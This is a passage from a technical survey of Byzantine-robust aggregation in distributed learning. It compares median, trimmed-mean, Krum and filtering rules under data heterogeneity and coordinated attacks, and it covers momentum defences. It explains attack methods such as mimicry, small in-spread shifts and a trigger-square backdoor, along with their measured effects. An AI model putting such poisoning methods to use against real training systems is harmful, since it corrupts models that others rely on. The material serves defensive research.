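With plain averaging, the attack reduced accuracy by 11 points for logistic regression and 17 points for the convolutional network. Both robust rules recovered almost all of the loss for logistic regression. For the convolutional network, accuracy was still 3.6 points below the result without an attack when using the trimmed mean, and 6.9 points below when using the median.

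Noise is a more likely cause of the median's lower score on the network than skewness. With ten workers, the median averages only the two middle values for each parameter, while the trimmed mean averages eight. Skewness probably doesn't explain the difference. Each worker had 6,000 images and used 600 per step, far more than the number of workers, so 1/N was small compared with 1/√(nN). Yin and colleagues didn't run the median without an attack, so their results don't show how much the Byzantine worker lowered the median's score.

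These are small tests from 2018, with at most two Byzantine workers. The server knew exactly how many values to trim, and the attackers did not try to exploit the rule. The networks were also far from fully trained, since convolutional networks can exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST. The median's theorem does not cover even the logistic regression. That model has at least 7,840 parameters (784 pixels times ten digits), so the theorem would require tens of thousands of workers instead of 40.

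### Models with many parameters

A small error in every parameter can add up to a large error in the whole vector. If each of d parameters is off by the same amount e, the vector is off by e√d.

Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and honest gradients have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical honest vector is then about √10,000 = 100 away from the mean. Byzantine workers can send the true mean plus 1 in every parameter, which is also 100 away. Each entry looks ordinary, so under a coordinate-wise rule they can slightly shift all 10,000 entries of the aggregate. But the Byzantine vectors are all displaced in the same direction, and along that direction they are 100 from the mean, while the honest vectors have a standard deviation of only 1. A rule that measures distance along directions other than the parameter axes can detect them.

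Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, analysed this under a single assumption about the gradient's distribution, that its variance is at most σ² in every direction. In units of σ, and apart from logarithms, the error bounds for strongly convex losses are:

- coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean: √(δd/N + d²/(nN))
- lower limit for any rule: √(δ/N + d/(nN))

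The error bound for the coordinate-wise rules is larger than the lower limit by a factor of √d in both parts. With δ = 0.1, N = 100 and d = 10,000, the Byzantine part is 3.2 for the coordinate-wise rules and 0.03 for the lower limit. A better proof could not remove this factor from the Byzantine part, because the coordinate-wise rules and the geometric median do have an error of order √(δd/N) on some distributions. The d² in the sampling part may be partly a product of the proof, since it also appears in one analysis of a better rule.

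The Byzantine part now grows with √δ instead of δ, because the assumption allows rare, very large gradients. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a quantity is almost always zero but takes a large value with probability about δ/N per data point, so about a fraction δ of honest workers hold a point with the large value. The server can't tell whether such workers are honest or Byzantine, and the true mean differs by about √(δ/N) between the two cases.

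With lighter-tailed gradients, which method is more accurate depends on d, the number of parameters. The 2019 analysis by Yin and colleagues gives a Byzantine error of δ√(d/N) for the median and √(δ/N) for filtering, which searches for suspicious directions. Ignoring constants, filtering is better once d exceeds 1/δ, which is only ten parameters when δ is 0.1.

### The cost of removing the √d factor

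In filtering, the server finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most. If the variance along that direction is small enough, the server returns the vectors' weighted average. Otherwise it reduces each vector's weight according to its squared distance from the mean along that direction, removes the furthest vector, and repeats.

Zhu and colleagues give the running time of filtering as about δn²d³, compared with nd for the median. For 100 workers and 1,000 parameters, with δ = 0.1, that is 10¹² operations instead of 10⁵. They note that specialised solvers could in theory make filtering almost as fast as the median. In their tests, they divided each layer into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filtered each block separately. Errors in separate blocks still add up, so for a model with a million parameters the error would grow by a factor of about √1,000, or 32, compared with 1,000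 for a coordinate-wise rule.

One group of researchers trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, with 20 of the 100 workers malicious. Filtering performed well under every attack they tried, while the median and the trimmed mean each failed against at least one. A variant that first averages random groups of updates has a better theoretical bound but did worse in these tests.

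*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen, which reduced the running time to roughly nd, ignoring logarithmic factors. RandEigen projects the updates onto a random space whose dimension grows only with log d. This roughly preserves the distances between updates, so the server can search for suspicious directions in the smaller space. RandEigen stops when the largest variance levels off, whereas earlier filters needed a threshold based on clean updates. It was about 15 times faster than earlier filtering with 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most 2%.

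The rule's error guarantee is proven only for Byzantine fractions δ up to 1/12, although the rule also worked in tests with 20%. The bound on the expected error doesn't grow with d, but it equals √20 · (2/δ + 2) times the honest updates' largest standard deviation in any direction. That multiplier is about 116 at δ = 1/12 and 900 at δ = 0.01, and the latter is larger than √d for any model with fewer than about 800,000 parameters. The bound gets worse as Byzantine workers become rarer, even though the problem gets easier, so the analysis is probably loose.

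## Failures on skewed or divided data without an attack

Robust rules can fail even when every worker is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) calls the median, the geometric median and Krum "middle-seekers" because each returns a point near the middle of the updates. Gradient descent uses the mean, which is close to the middle when honest gradients form a single symmetric cluster, but many real gradients don't. The paper attributes the failures to the emphasis in classical robust statistics on a high breakdown point over accuracy.

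### Two clusters and a long tail

Suppose an odd number n of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean approaches 0 as n grows, but the median is one of the values sent, so it is always +1 or −1. If 53 of 101 workers send +1 and 48 send −1, the mean is about 0.05 and the median is 1. Krum also outputs +1 or −1, since it always picks one of the received vectors.

In this example the median's sign changes at random from round to round, so its errors partly cancel over time. They don't cancel when the clusters are unequal. Suppose each worker sends +1 with probability 0.6 and −1.5 with probability 0.4. The expected gradient is again 0, so the parameter should stay where it is. But with 101 workers, the median is +1 in about 98% of rounds, and adding workers brings that share closer to 100%.

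A single cluster can cause the same problem if it has a long tail on one side. Karimireddy and colleagues use the density

p(x) = 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1,

which has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. Half of the probability lies below 2^(1/3), so the median is about 1.26. More workers only make the server's estimate of 1.26 more precise. Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the median does not cover this density, because its third moment is infinite.

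The same gap appears in the trained model. Suppose the model has one parameter θ and its loss on a data point x is (θ − x)²/2, so the gradient is θ − x. If x follows the density above, the expected gradient is zero at θ = 1.5, which minimizes the expected loss, but the median gradient is zero at θ = 1.26. With many workers, each using one data point per round, training with the median therefore settles near 1.26, where the expected gradient is still −0.24.

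Karimireddy and colleagues proved that there are simple convex problems, with gradient noise of bounded variance, on which ordinary distributed SGD converges to the optimum but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum almost surely do not. This is true for any number of workers, even if all are honest and draw from the same distribution.

### The trimmed mean on the same examples

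The theorem does not mention the trimmed mean, whose behaviour depends on b, the number of values that the server drops from each end. With b = 0 it is the plain mean and has no such bias. For the density 3/x⁴ and a large number of workers, dropping a fraction β = b/n from each end gives

TM = (3/2) · [(1 − β)^(2/3) − β^(2/3)] / (1 − 2β).

| Fraction dropped from each end | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 1.50 |
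| 1% | 1.45 |
| 10% | 1.34 |
| 20% | 1.30 |
| Almost 50% (median) | 1.26 |

Dropping 10% of the values from each end moves the result about two-thirds of the way from the mean to the median. The bias grows quickly at first because trimming the top removes the largest values first, while the values at the bottom are all close to 1.

Two clusters of similar size distort the trimmed mean much less than the median. If 53 workers send +1, 48 send −1 and b is 20, the server drops 20 values of each kind and averages the remaining 33 and 28. The result is 5/61, or about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the mean and 1 for the median. A small cluster at one end of the range is a bigger problem for the trimmed mean, because the server drops all of the cluster's values if it has no more than b members.

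### Digit recognition with one image per worker

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the rules on an unbalanced version of the MNIST digits, in which each of the ten classes had half as many images as the one before, so the most common class made up about half of the data. They shuffled the images and divided them equally among 16 honest workers, so every worker drew from the same distribution. In each round, each worker computed its gradient from one image.

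Krum and the rules based on the median and the geometric median could not get past 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common classes in the test set. The test set had the same imbalance as the training data. The networks had learned only those two of the ten classes.

Images of the same class produce similar gradients, so in most rounds the middle of the 16 gradients reflects the common classes. The effect is easy to calculate for the biases in the last layer of a classifier. There is usually one for each class, and it raises or lowers the probability of that class for every image. If the network gives an image probability p for a class, the gradient for that class's bias is p − 1 when the image belongs to the class and p when it doesn't.

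The third most common class accounts for one image in eight, so a network that cannot yet tell images apart should give it a probability of p = 1/8 for every image. In a typical round, two workers have an image of this class and send a bias gradient of −7/8, while the other 14 send +1/8. These gradients sum to zero, so averaging leaves the bias unchanged. The median is +1/8, which lowers the bias. The median stays positive as p falls, so it keeps pushing the probability of this class towards zero.

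This calculation is too simple to predict the whole result, because it implies that the median would also suppress the second most common class. The networks did learn that class, presumably because most of their parameters respond to the content of the image.

The trimmed mean had no such ceiling. Karimireddy and colleagues explain this by its inclusion of gradients from the tail of the distribution, but their settings suggest a simpler reason. They set the amount of trimming to the Byzantine fraction, which was zero in this test, so the rule apparently dropped nothing and was the same as plain averaging. A server that expects attackers would trim even when none are present. With b = 2, it would drop both −7/8 values in the example and return +1/8, as the median does. With b = 1, one of those values would remain and the result would be about +0.05.

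The test is therefore weak evidence of how the trimmed mean performs in normal use, and it also used an extreme batch size. Karimireddy and colleagues advise caution with the median and Krum when batches are small or the data are heavy-tailed, as is common with unbalanced datasets and language tasks. They think these rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, because the gradient noise is then close to a bell curve.

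### Data divided by class

Larger batches do not help if the workers hold different kinds of data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested this with another unbalanced version of MNIST, whose largest class was about 500 times the size of the smallest. They sorted the images by class and divided the sorted list equally among the workers, all of them honest. Each worker used 32 images per step. The paper gives the number of workers as 20 in one place and 24 in another.

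| Rule | Accuracy, shuffled data | Accuracy, data divided by class |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |

With shuffled data, the median was about one point less accurate than averaging. Dividing the data by class made almost no difference to averaging but lowered the median's accuracy by 17 points. A network would reach 80% accuracy by learning the two most common classes and part of the third. Averaging the updates in random pairs before taking the median raised its accuracy to 95.59%.

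The reason that batch size matters in one case and not in the other is clear if worker i's gradient is split into three parts:

gᵢ = ∇L(θ) + [∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)] + sampling noise.

The first part is the gradient the server tries to estimate. As the batch grows, the sampling noise shrinks and the batch average becomes less skewed. The part in brackets comes from the difference between worker i's data and everyone's data. Its mean square is at most G², and it does not depend on the batch size. When the workers share one distribution, this part is small, so larger batches bring all the gradients, and therefore their median, close to ∇L(θ).

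With shuffled data, a worker's batch of 64 images contains about eight from the third most common class. The gradient for that class's bias at p = 1/8 is usually within about 0.04 of zero, so the median over the workers is also close to zero. If the data is divided by class instead, about 21 of the researchers' 24 workers have no images of this class and three have little else. The 21 send +1/8 and the three send −7/8, regardless of batch size. The median is +1/8 in every round, and a trimmed mean with b = 3 would give the same result.

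Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate the problem by assigning +1 and −1 alternately to an odd number of workers. The earlier random example used the same values, but here each worker keeps its value throughout training, so the majority never changes and the errors never cancel. A rule that selects updates would have to select each honest worker about equally often to avoid this.

### Where training stops

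Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) had already reported this failure in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*. Their example has three honest workers with the losses (θ − 1)²/2, (θ − 2)²/2 and (θ − 10)²/2. The average loss is lowest at θ = 13/3, or about 4.33. The three gradients are θ − 1, θ − 2 and θ − 10, and their median is always θ − 2, so training with the median stops at θ = 2, where the average gradient is about −2.33. More rounds, or more data of the same kind on each worker, would not bring it closer to zero. With three workers, the trimmed mean with b = 1 stops at the same point.

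The paper's theorem for the general case guarantees only that training reaches a point where the remaining gradient is of the same order as the gap between the median and the mean. The mean and the median of any set of numbers are at most one standard deviation apart, so if all workers are honest and send exact gradients, the coordinate-wise median is within G of the average gradient. In the three-worker example, G is about 4.03 and the gap is 2.33.

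Chen and colleagues also found that adding noise can help. If every worker adds wide, symmetric noise to its gradient, the separate clusters merge into a single peak near the mean. The difference between the expected median and the mean then shrinks at least as fast as 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. However, the median itself fluctuates more, and the researchers point out that a wider spread among honest workers probably lets Byzantine workers shift it further.

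Estimating a gradient from a small batch adds noise of roughly this kind. Chen and colleagues tested this with a related method in which the server takes a majority vote on the sign of each parameter's gradient. With an odd number of workers, the result is the sign of the median. Each machine held examples of only one or two of the ten digits. When the machines used all their data in every step, training stalled while the gradient was still large. When they used random subsets instead, the gradient became small. Larger batches may therefore make a median-based rule perform worse on data divided by class. The noise was too weak to close the gap completely, and Chen and colleagues suspect that random exploration of other models also helped.

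### Honest hospitals

Sorting images by class divides the data unusually sharply. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the effect on medical data already divided among real hospitals or regions. All of them were honest, but the server used b = 1 in case one was not, and it weighted every hospital equally.

| Task | Workers | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
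| Classifying skin images (balanced accuracy) | 6 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Ranking cancer patients by survival (pairs in the right order) | 6 | 82.0% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Detecting heart disease (accuracy) | 4 | 70.9% | 72.8% | 72.8% |

The losses on the first two tasks are much smaller than on the sorted digits. The trimmed mean loses less than the median, as expected when it drops only one value from each end. With four workers and b = 1, the two rules are identical, so they tie on the heart data.

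Both rules reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. For the skin images, this was the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images. The median gave it about half the influence it would have had under equal weighting. For heart disease, it was the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, and its influence also fell by about half.

That probably explains why the robust rules did better than averaging on the heart data. Equal weighting gives those 30 patients a quarter of the influence, although the hospital has only 6% of the training data. The accuracy in the table counts every test patient equally, so giving this hospital less weight can raise the accuracy. Weighting the average by number of patients gave 74.3%, better than either robust rule. The models in these tests were linear, and the network that processed the skin images stayed fixed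 during training, so deep networks might behave differently.

### Attackers who copy an honest worker

An attacker can exploit divided data without sending anything unusual. In the attack that Karimireddy and colleagues call mimicry, all Byzantine workers send copies of one honest worker's update. To choose that worker, they estimate the direction in which honest updates vary most, using roughly the first pass over the data, and then pick the worker whose updates lie furthest along it.

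The researchers tested this on the balanced MNIST data with 20 honest and five Byzantine workers. The images were sorted by class, so about two honest workers held each digit. The attackers copied one of these workers, so seven out of 25 workers reported on that digit instead of two out of 20.

| Rule | Accuracy, shuffled data | Accuracy, data divided by class |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.20% | 92.73% |
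| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |

All scores are lower than in the earlier test, partly because training lasted 600 steps instead of 4,500. On shuffled data, the workers' updates are similar, so an attack that copies one of them has little effect. On divided data, the median scores 28 points lower than averaging under the same attack.

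Some of that loss may not be due to the copies. With only two of 20 workers holding each digit, the median would probably have done badly without them, but the researchers did not report a run of the median on the same balanced, divided data without an attack.

Averaging tolerates copied updates because a copy can't be larger than the honest update it imitates. If the honest mean is m and a fraction δ of the workers send the copied vector v, the server computes (1 − δ)m + δv, so the error is δ‖v − m‖. When δ = 0.2, the error is a fifth of the distance between m and v.

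The same five copies can determine the median. Suppose ten honest workers send +1 for some parameter and ten send −1, so the honest mean is 0. If the target sends +1, the server receives 15 values of +1 and ten of −1. The mean is then 0.2, the trimmed mean with b = 5 is 0.33, and the median is 1.

Over a whole vector, this makes the median resemble the target. In an example that Karimireddy and colleagues use, every honest worker's value for each parameter is +1 or −1 at random. With 25 honest workers, the median matches any particular worker on about 58% of the parameters. If five of the others copy that worker, the median matches it on about 92%. Krum is even more vulnerable, because each copy has five neighbours at distance zero, which makes its total distance small. Krum can then output the target's update round after round, so the model learns from little more than one digit.

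A filter that selects updates by their position cannot remove the copies and keep the honest original, because they are all in the same place. If the server rejects every update there, it also loses the honest worker's update, and that worker may be one of only two with examples of a particular digit.

The server could keep only one vector from each group of exact duplicates, since two honest workers who use random batches rarely send identical vectors. But attackers can avoid this check by adding a little noise to each copy, or by computing real gradients from data like the target's. The server would then receive six similar but distinct updates. Six honest workers with similar data could send the same updates, and all six should then count, but the server cannot distinguish the two cases from the vectors alone.

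## Small coordinated deviations within the honest spread

Mimicry exploits differences between workers' data. When all workers draw from the same distribution, attackers can hide in the sampling noise instead. Honest workers' gradients differ because they use different random batches, and the server can't tell how much of any difference is due to chance. If several Byzantine workers shift their updates slightly in the same direction, each update looks like one from an honest worker with an unusual batch. The honest errors mostly cancel because they point in many directions, while the shared shift remains in the aggregate.

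Trimming does not prevent small coordinated deviations. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves that trimming removes any Byzantine value outside the honest range if b is at least f. The surviving Byzantine values can still lie anywhere within that range, including all on the same side.

### Twenty honest workers and five colluders

Suppose 20 honest workers each send the true gradient of one parameter plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Five colluders all send the same lower value, and the trimmed mean uses b = 5. The table shows how far each rule's output falls below the true gradient on average.

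| Colluders' value | Median | Trimmed mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below every honest value | 0.32σ | 0.42σ | No limit |
| One σ below the true gradient | 0.32σ | 0.31σ | 0.20σ |

The median is the 13th of the 25 values. With five colluders below it, it is the eighth-lowest honest value, about 0.32σ below the centre of the honest distribution. Moving the colluders further down does not change the median. The trimmed mean drops the five distant colluders but also the five highest honest values, and the lowest three-quarters of a normal distribution average −0.42σ. These figures are exact for a very large number of workers in the same proportions. With only 20 honest workers, the values in the first row are about 0.31σ and 0.40σ.

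When the colluders are only one σ below the true gradient, about three honest values are lower than theirs. The server then drops those three values and two of the colluders' values, so three colluders remain in the average. The plain mean moves by 0.20σ because the colluders make up a fifth of the workers. Its error is the smallest of the three rules when the colluders stay close to the true gradient, but it has no upper limit when they move further away.

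Krum does worse than all three when the model has many parameters. Suppose the colluders send the true gradient minus σ in each of d parameters. The squared distance between a colluder and an honest worker is then about 2dσ², half from the shift and half from the honest worker's noise. It is also about 2dσ² between two honest workers, but zero between two colluders. Krum picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. That sum is about 36dσ² for an honest worker and 28dσ² for a colluder, so Krum outputs a colluder's vector, which is wrong by σ in every parameter.

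A shift of 0.32σ is hard to notice in a single round because the median also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.29σ. Over many rounds, however, the shift accumulates faster than the random errors. If the true gradient stayed the same for 100 rounds at learning rate η, the random errors would add up to about 2.9ησ, while the shift would add up to 32ησ.

### The median's direction near a minimum

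Early in training, the true gradient may be much larger than σ, in which case a shift of 0.32σ does little harm. Near a minimum, the true gradient approaches zero, but the noise from random batches usually doesn't. Once a parameter's true gradient is below 0.32σ, the colluders can flip the median's sign on average, so a typical step raises the loss.

Training then settles away from the minimum. For example, the loss μθ²/2 has gradient μθ and curvature μ. With the median, training stops near θ = 0.32σ/μ, where the gradient and the shift cancel. The loss there is about 0.05σ²/μ above its minimum, and further rounds do not reduce it. With the trimmed mean and distant colluders, the excess loss is about 0.09σ²/μ. Quadrupling the batch size would halve σ and reduce both excess losses to a quarter.

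Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, based a criticism of earlier guarantees on this effect. Those guarantees limit the distance between the server's output and the true gradient. A small step lowers the loss only if the two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, which means that their inner product is positive. The researchers proved that Byzantine workers can make the inner product of the true gradient and the expected median negative when n = 2f + 1 and every component of the true gradient is smaller in size than

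σ/√(n − f − 1),

where σ is a lower limit on the standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the threshold is about 0.29σ.

In the proof, the Byzantine workers put all their values beyond the honest ones, on the side opposite the true gradient. The median is then the most extreme honest value on that side. For example, if the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their mean is 0.1. Two Byzantine values of −4 and −2 make the median −0.1. The Byzantine values are obvious outliers, but the median depends only on which side of the honest values they fall on, so it stays within the honest range and still has the wrong sign.

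The threshold is conservative for normally distributed noise. With such noise, the lowest of 13 honest values is on average about 1.67σ below their true mean, so the median can change sign even when the true gradient is larger than σ. But this case is extreme, because almost half of the workers are Byzantine. With five colluders out of 25, the median changes sign when the true gradient falls to 0.32σ.

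Xie and colleagues also ran tests with 25 workers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training with the median failed when 12 workers sent large vectors opposed to the true gradient, and training with Krum failed when 11 workers sent small ones.

The researchers accept that the earlier theorems are correct but argue that a limit on distance is not enough. They propose that the expected inner product between a robust rule's output and the true gradient should never be negative. This is very strict, because any fixed bias, however small, violates it close enough to a minimum. Yin and colleagues' guarantee for strongly convex losses allows such violations and still limits how far the final model is from the best one. The harm from the bias depends on the noise and the curvature of the loss.

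### Lost accuracy on CIFAR-10

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) first measured the damage from small shifts by shifting every parameter on every worker and using plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation reduced accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and a full standard deviation reduced it to 20.9%. On the MNIST digits, the same shifts reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%. They attribute the smaller drops on MNIST to closer agreement among workers on the easier task, which makes each standard deviation a smaller shift.

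In an experiment on CIFAR-10, about 20% of the 51 workers colluded and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. They did not need to see the honest updates, because all workers drew from the same distribution and the colluders could estimate the mean and spread from their own data.

| Rule | Share of accuracy lost | Remaining accuracy, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28% | 43% |
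| Variant of the trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The variant of the trimmed mean averages the n − 2f values nearest to the median for each parameter. Baruch and colleagues expected the ordinary trimmed mean to behave like this variant, but they did not test the ordinary trimmed mean or the median. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates and then applies the same variant. Averaging did best and Krum worst, as in the 25-worker calculation. Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers colluded.

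Averaging was the best choice only because the colluders had designed their updates to get past the other rules. A single colluder could have controlled the average completely by sending a huge vector instead. The network was also weak (standard networks reach well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10), so the exact losses may not carry over to better models.

Attackers can also hide backdoors within the honest spread. In another test, colluders trained the network to misclassify images that contained a small bright square. With the variant of the trimmed mean, the network gave the attackers' chosen answer for 80.7% of such CIFAR-10 images, while its accuracy on normal images was still 55.6%. With averaging, it gave that answer for only 7.3% of the images with the square, because the honest updates diluted the change. In an MNIST test with larger changes, however, the network trained with averaging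 gave the attackers' answer every time.

### The limit for methods that ignore who sent what

The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all treat each round separately, and the order of the updates within a round does not affect the result. In 2021, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every method with these two properties can be left with an error that more training does not remove.

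The theorem concerns strongly convex losses. The constant μ is the loss's minimum curvature, called λ in Yin and colleagues' bound. Let σ² be the variance of an honest worker's gradient. For any method that ignores who sent each update, there is a problem on which its expected loss stays above the minimum by at least an amount of order

δσ²/μ.

The flatter the loss, the smaller μ is and the larger the error can be.

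The proof constructs two situations that such a method cannot distinguish. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, up to 240 of them Byzantine, and a single parameter θ.

- In one situation, all workers are honest. A worker's gradient is usually μθ, but with a probability of 4% it is μθ − 5σ. The average gradient is μθ − 0.2σ, so the best model is θ = 0.2σ/μ.
- In the other, every honest gradient is exactly μθ, so the best model is θ = 0. In each round, some of the 240 Byzantine workers send μθ − 5σ, in the same numbers that chance would produce if everyone were honest.

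In both situations, the server receives about 40 low values per round. Without the names, the two sets of messages follow the same pattern, so the method produces the same model. That model must be at least 0.1σ/μ away from one of the two best models. In general, the distance between the best models is proportional to √δ, so the excess loss is proportional to δ.

With normal noise, small values of δ do less damage. The median's shift is then roughly proportional to δ, and the excess loss to δ². The theorem's larger error comes from noise with rare, large values, which a few Byzantine workers can imitate.

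The theorem also needs many workers. For t rounds, δn must be at least 4(1 + log t), so that the number of rare honest values almost never exceeds the number of Byzantine workers available to copy them. With δ = 0.2 and 1,000 rounds, this requires about 160 workers. The theorem so does not cover long training runs with 25 workers, although the earlier calculation shows that the median and trimmed mean have a lasting error in such runs too.

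The server could distinguish the two situations by recording which workers send the low values in each round. These workers change from round to round when everyone is honest, but are always the same 240 in an attack. This works only if the set of Byzantine workers stays fixed. If attackers could take over different workers in each round, or send updates under other workers' names, the same lower limit would also apply to methods with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to prevent impersonation.

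In 2021, Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed a method that uses such records to exclude workers who look suspicious over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues object that permanent exclusion is risky, and that periodically clearing the list of suspects makes the results sensitive to the chosen interval.

### Worker momentum

The published version of *A Little Is Enough* notes that the attack depends on a high enough variance between workers' gradients. Worker momentum reduces this variance without excluding anyone. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its own gradients,

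mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ,

and sends mᵢ to the server instead of gᵢ. The constant β is between 0 and 1, and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. The server applies the median, the trimmed mean or another rule to these averages. The server itself does not need to store anything, because each worker's mᵢ already contains its history.

An honest worker's noise is independent from round to round, so it partly cancels in the running average. If the true gradient changes slowly, the variance of the noise settles at

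σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β).

With β = 0.9, the standard deviation falls from σ to 0.23σ. Averaging does not shrink a constant bias, so a colluder who keeps sending a value one σ too low is now more than four of the reduced standard deviations from the honest centre.

Colluders who know β can shrink their deviations to stay inside the narrower spread, but this reduces their influence. In the 25-worker example with β = 0.9, the largest shift falls from 0.32σ to 0.07σ for the median and from 0.42σ to 0.10σ for the trimmed mean. The excess loss is proportional to the square of the shift, so it becomes about 19 times smaller.

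The order of the two steps matters. If the server combined ordinary gradients first and then averaged the results over several rounds, the average would still contain the 0.32σ shift present in each result.

A larger β narrows the honest spread further, but it also makes the average slower to respond. With β = 0.99, it reflects gradients from about the last 100 models, many of them out of date. The learning rate therefore has to fall as β approaches 1. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce both the learning rate and 1 − β in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. They prove that the average of ‖∇L(θ)‖² over the T rounds is then of order

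σ · √((1/n + δ)/T).

This tends to zero as T grows, so sampling noise no longer leaves a permanent error. Without Byzantine workers, δ is zero and the result is the usual SGD rate. With 25 workers, raising δ from 0 to 0.2 increases the sum in the brackets from 0.04 to 0.24, so training needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy, ignoring constants. Adding workers reduces 1/n but not δ. The researchers also obtained a faster rate, of order 1/T^(2/3), by correcting the momentum for the movement of the model.

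The theorem requires a rule whose squared error is at most proportional to δ. Such a rule must equal the mean when δ is zero, which the plain median generally does not. Ruan and colleagues' 2026 analysis covers a wider class of rules, using a coefficient κ for the largest possible ratio of a rule's squared error to the variance of the honest updates. Under the simple G² condition, the bound on the squared gradient includes a permanent error of order κσ² + κG² without momentum, and only κG² with it.

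Ruan and colleagues also proved that both the noise error without momentum and the error from differing data are unavoidable for the class as a whole. Their proof uses specially constructed rules that always err in the most harmful direction the coefficient κ allows, so a particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, may do better on a particular problem.

The error κG² remains because a worker's data have the same effect in every round, so averaging over rounds preserves that effect, as it preserves a colluder's steady bias. Momentum does not stop mimicry either, because the copied worker differs from the others just as persistently.

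### Tests with momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues tested worker momentum by training a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 in tests of the attack by Xie and colleagues. Each worker used 32 images per step. Without momentum, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* clearly reduced the accuracy of every robust rule. Momentum generally improved all the rules, including the median and the trimmed mean, and it helped most against these two attacks, both from 2019. Centred clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can move the result, performed best.

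In 2026 experiments, Ruan and colleagues separated the effect of noise from that of differences in workers' data. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, using the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum as aggregation rules. With no attack, the rules performed much worse than averaging when workers had similar data but used only one image per step. Adding momentum with β = 0.9 brought their performance close to that of averaging. When workers had very different data and used 64 images per step, momentum made almost no difference, and the rules remained worse than averaging.

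The researchers then combined single-image batches with very different data and made four of the 17 workers Byzantine. Momentum improved the results under each of three attacks, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*, but the rules still did worse than an average of the honest workers alone. Tests on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. The theory predicts both the improvement and the remaining gap.

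Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, found much larger gaps for the median. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest workers, five Byzantine workers and β = 0.9. The workers held very different mixes of classes. The server averaged the updates in random pairs before applying each rule. They tested both ordinary SGD steps and Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix's update so that all its directions have similar strength.

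| Optimiser and rule | No attack | Attackers send the honest mean reversed | Attackers send a tenth of the honest mean, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, averaging | 40.6% | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| SGD, median | 19.9% | 11.3% | 16.9% |
| Muon, averaging | 89.2% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| Muon, median | 70.3% | 28.0% | 60.3% |

These attacks hardly affect averaging, because the attackers' vectors are at most as long as the honest mean. If five workers send the honest mean reversed, the average still points the right way, at 60% of its honest length. The median was already 19 to 21 points behind without an attack, so much of its loss comes from differences between the workers' data. The researchers did not test the trimmed mean.

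The strength of the attack strongly affects such comparisons. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses a stricter test for the trimmed mean with worker momentum, in which attackers choose the size of their deviation to move the server's result as far as possible from the honest mean. By contrast, Malinovsky and colleagues describe their version of the attack from *A Little Is Enough* as mild, since it shifts each value by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

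They also varied β while aggregating the paired updates with the geometric median. The colluders shifted each parameter by about 0.45 standard deviations against the honest mean.

| β | SGD, no attack | SGD, attack | Muon, no attack | Muon, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | 47.1% | 40.9% | 75.5% | 73.4% |
| 0.7 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 88.2% | 82.7% |
| 0.9 | 39.8% | 24.8% | 88.0% | 74.0% |
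| 0.97 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 78.3% | 51.0% |

Moderate momentum helped Muon, but under attack, SGD did best with no momentum. Differences between the workers' data may explain part of this. The colluders measured their shift in standard deviations of the honest updates, and much of that spread came from these differences, which momentum cannot average away. Momentum also removes random noise that can bring a median-based rule closer to the mean when workers hold different data. Slow training is another likely cause, because SGD with a momentum coefficient of β = 0.97 did badly even without an attack. The runs lasted only 500 rounds, and the researchers did not retune the learning rate for each β.

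## How differing data limits every rule

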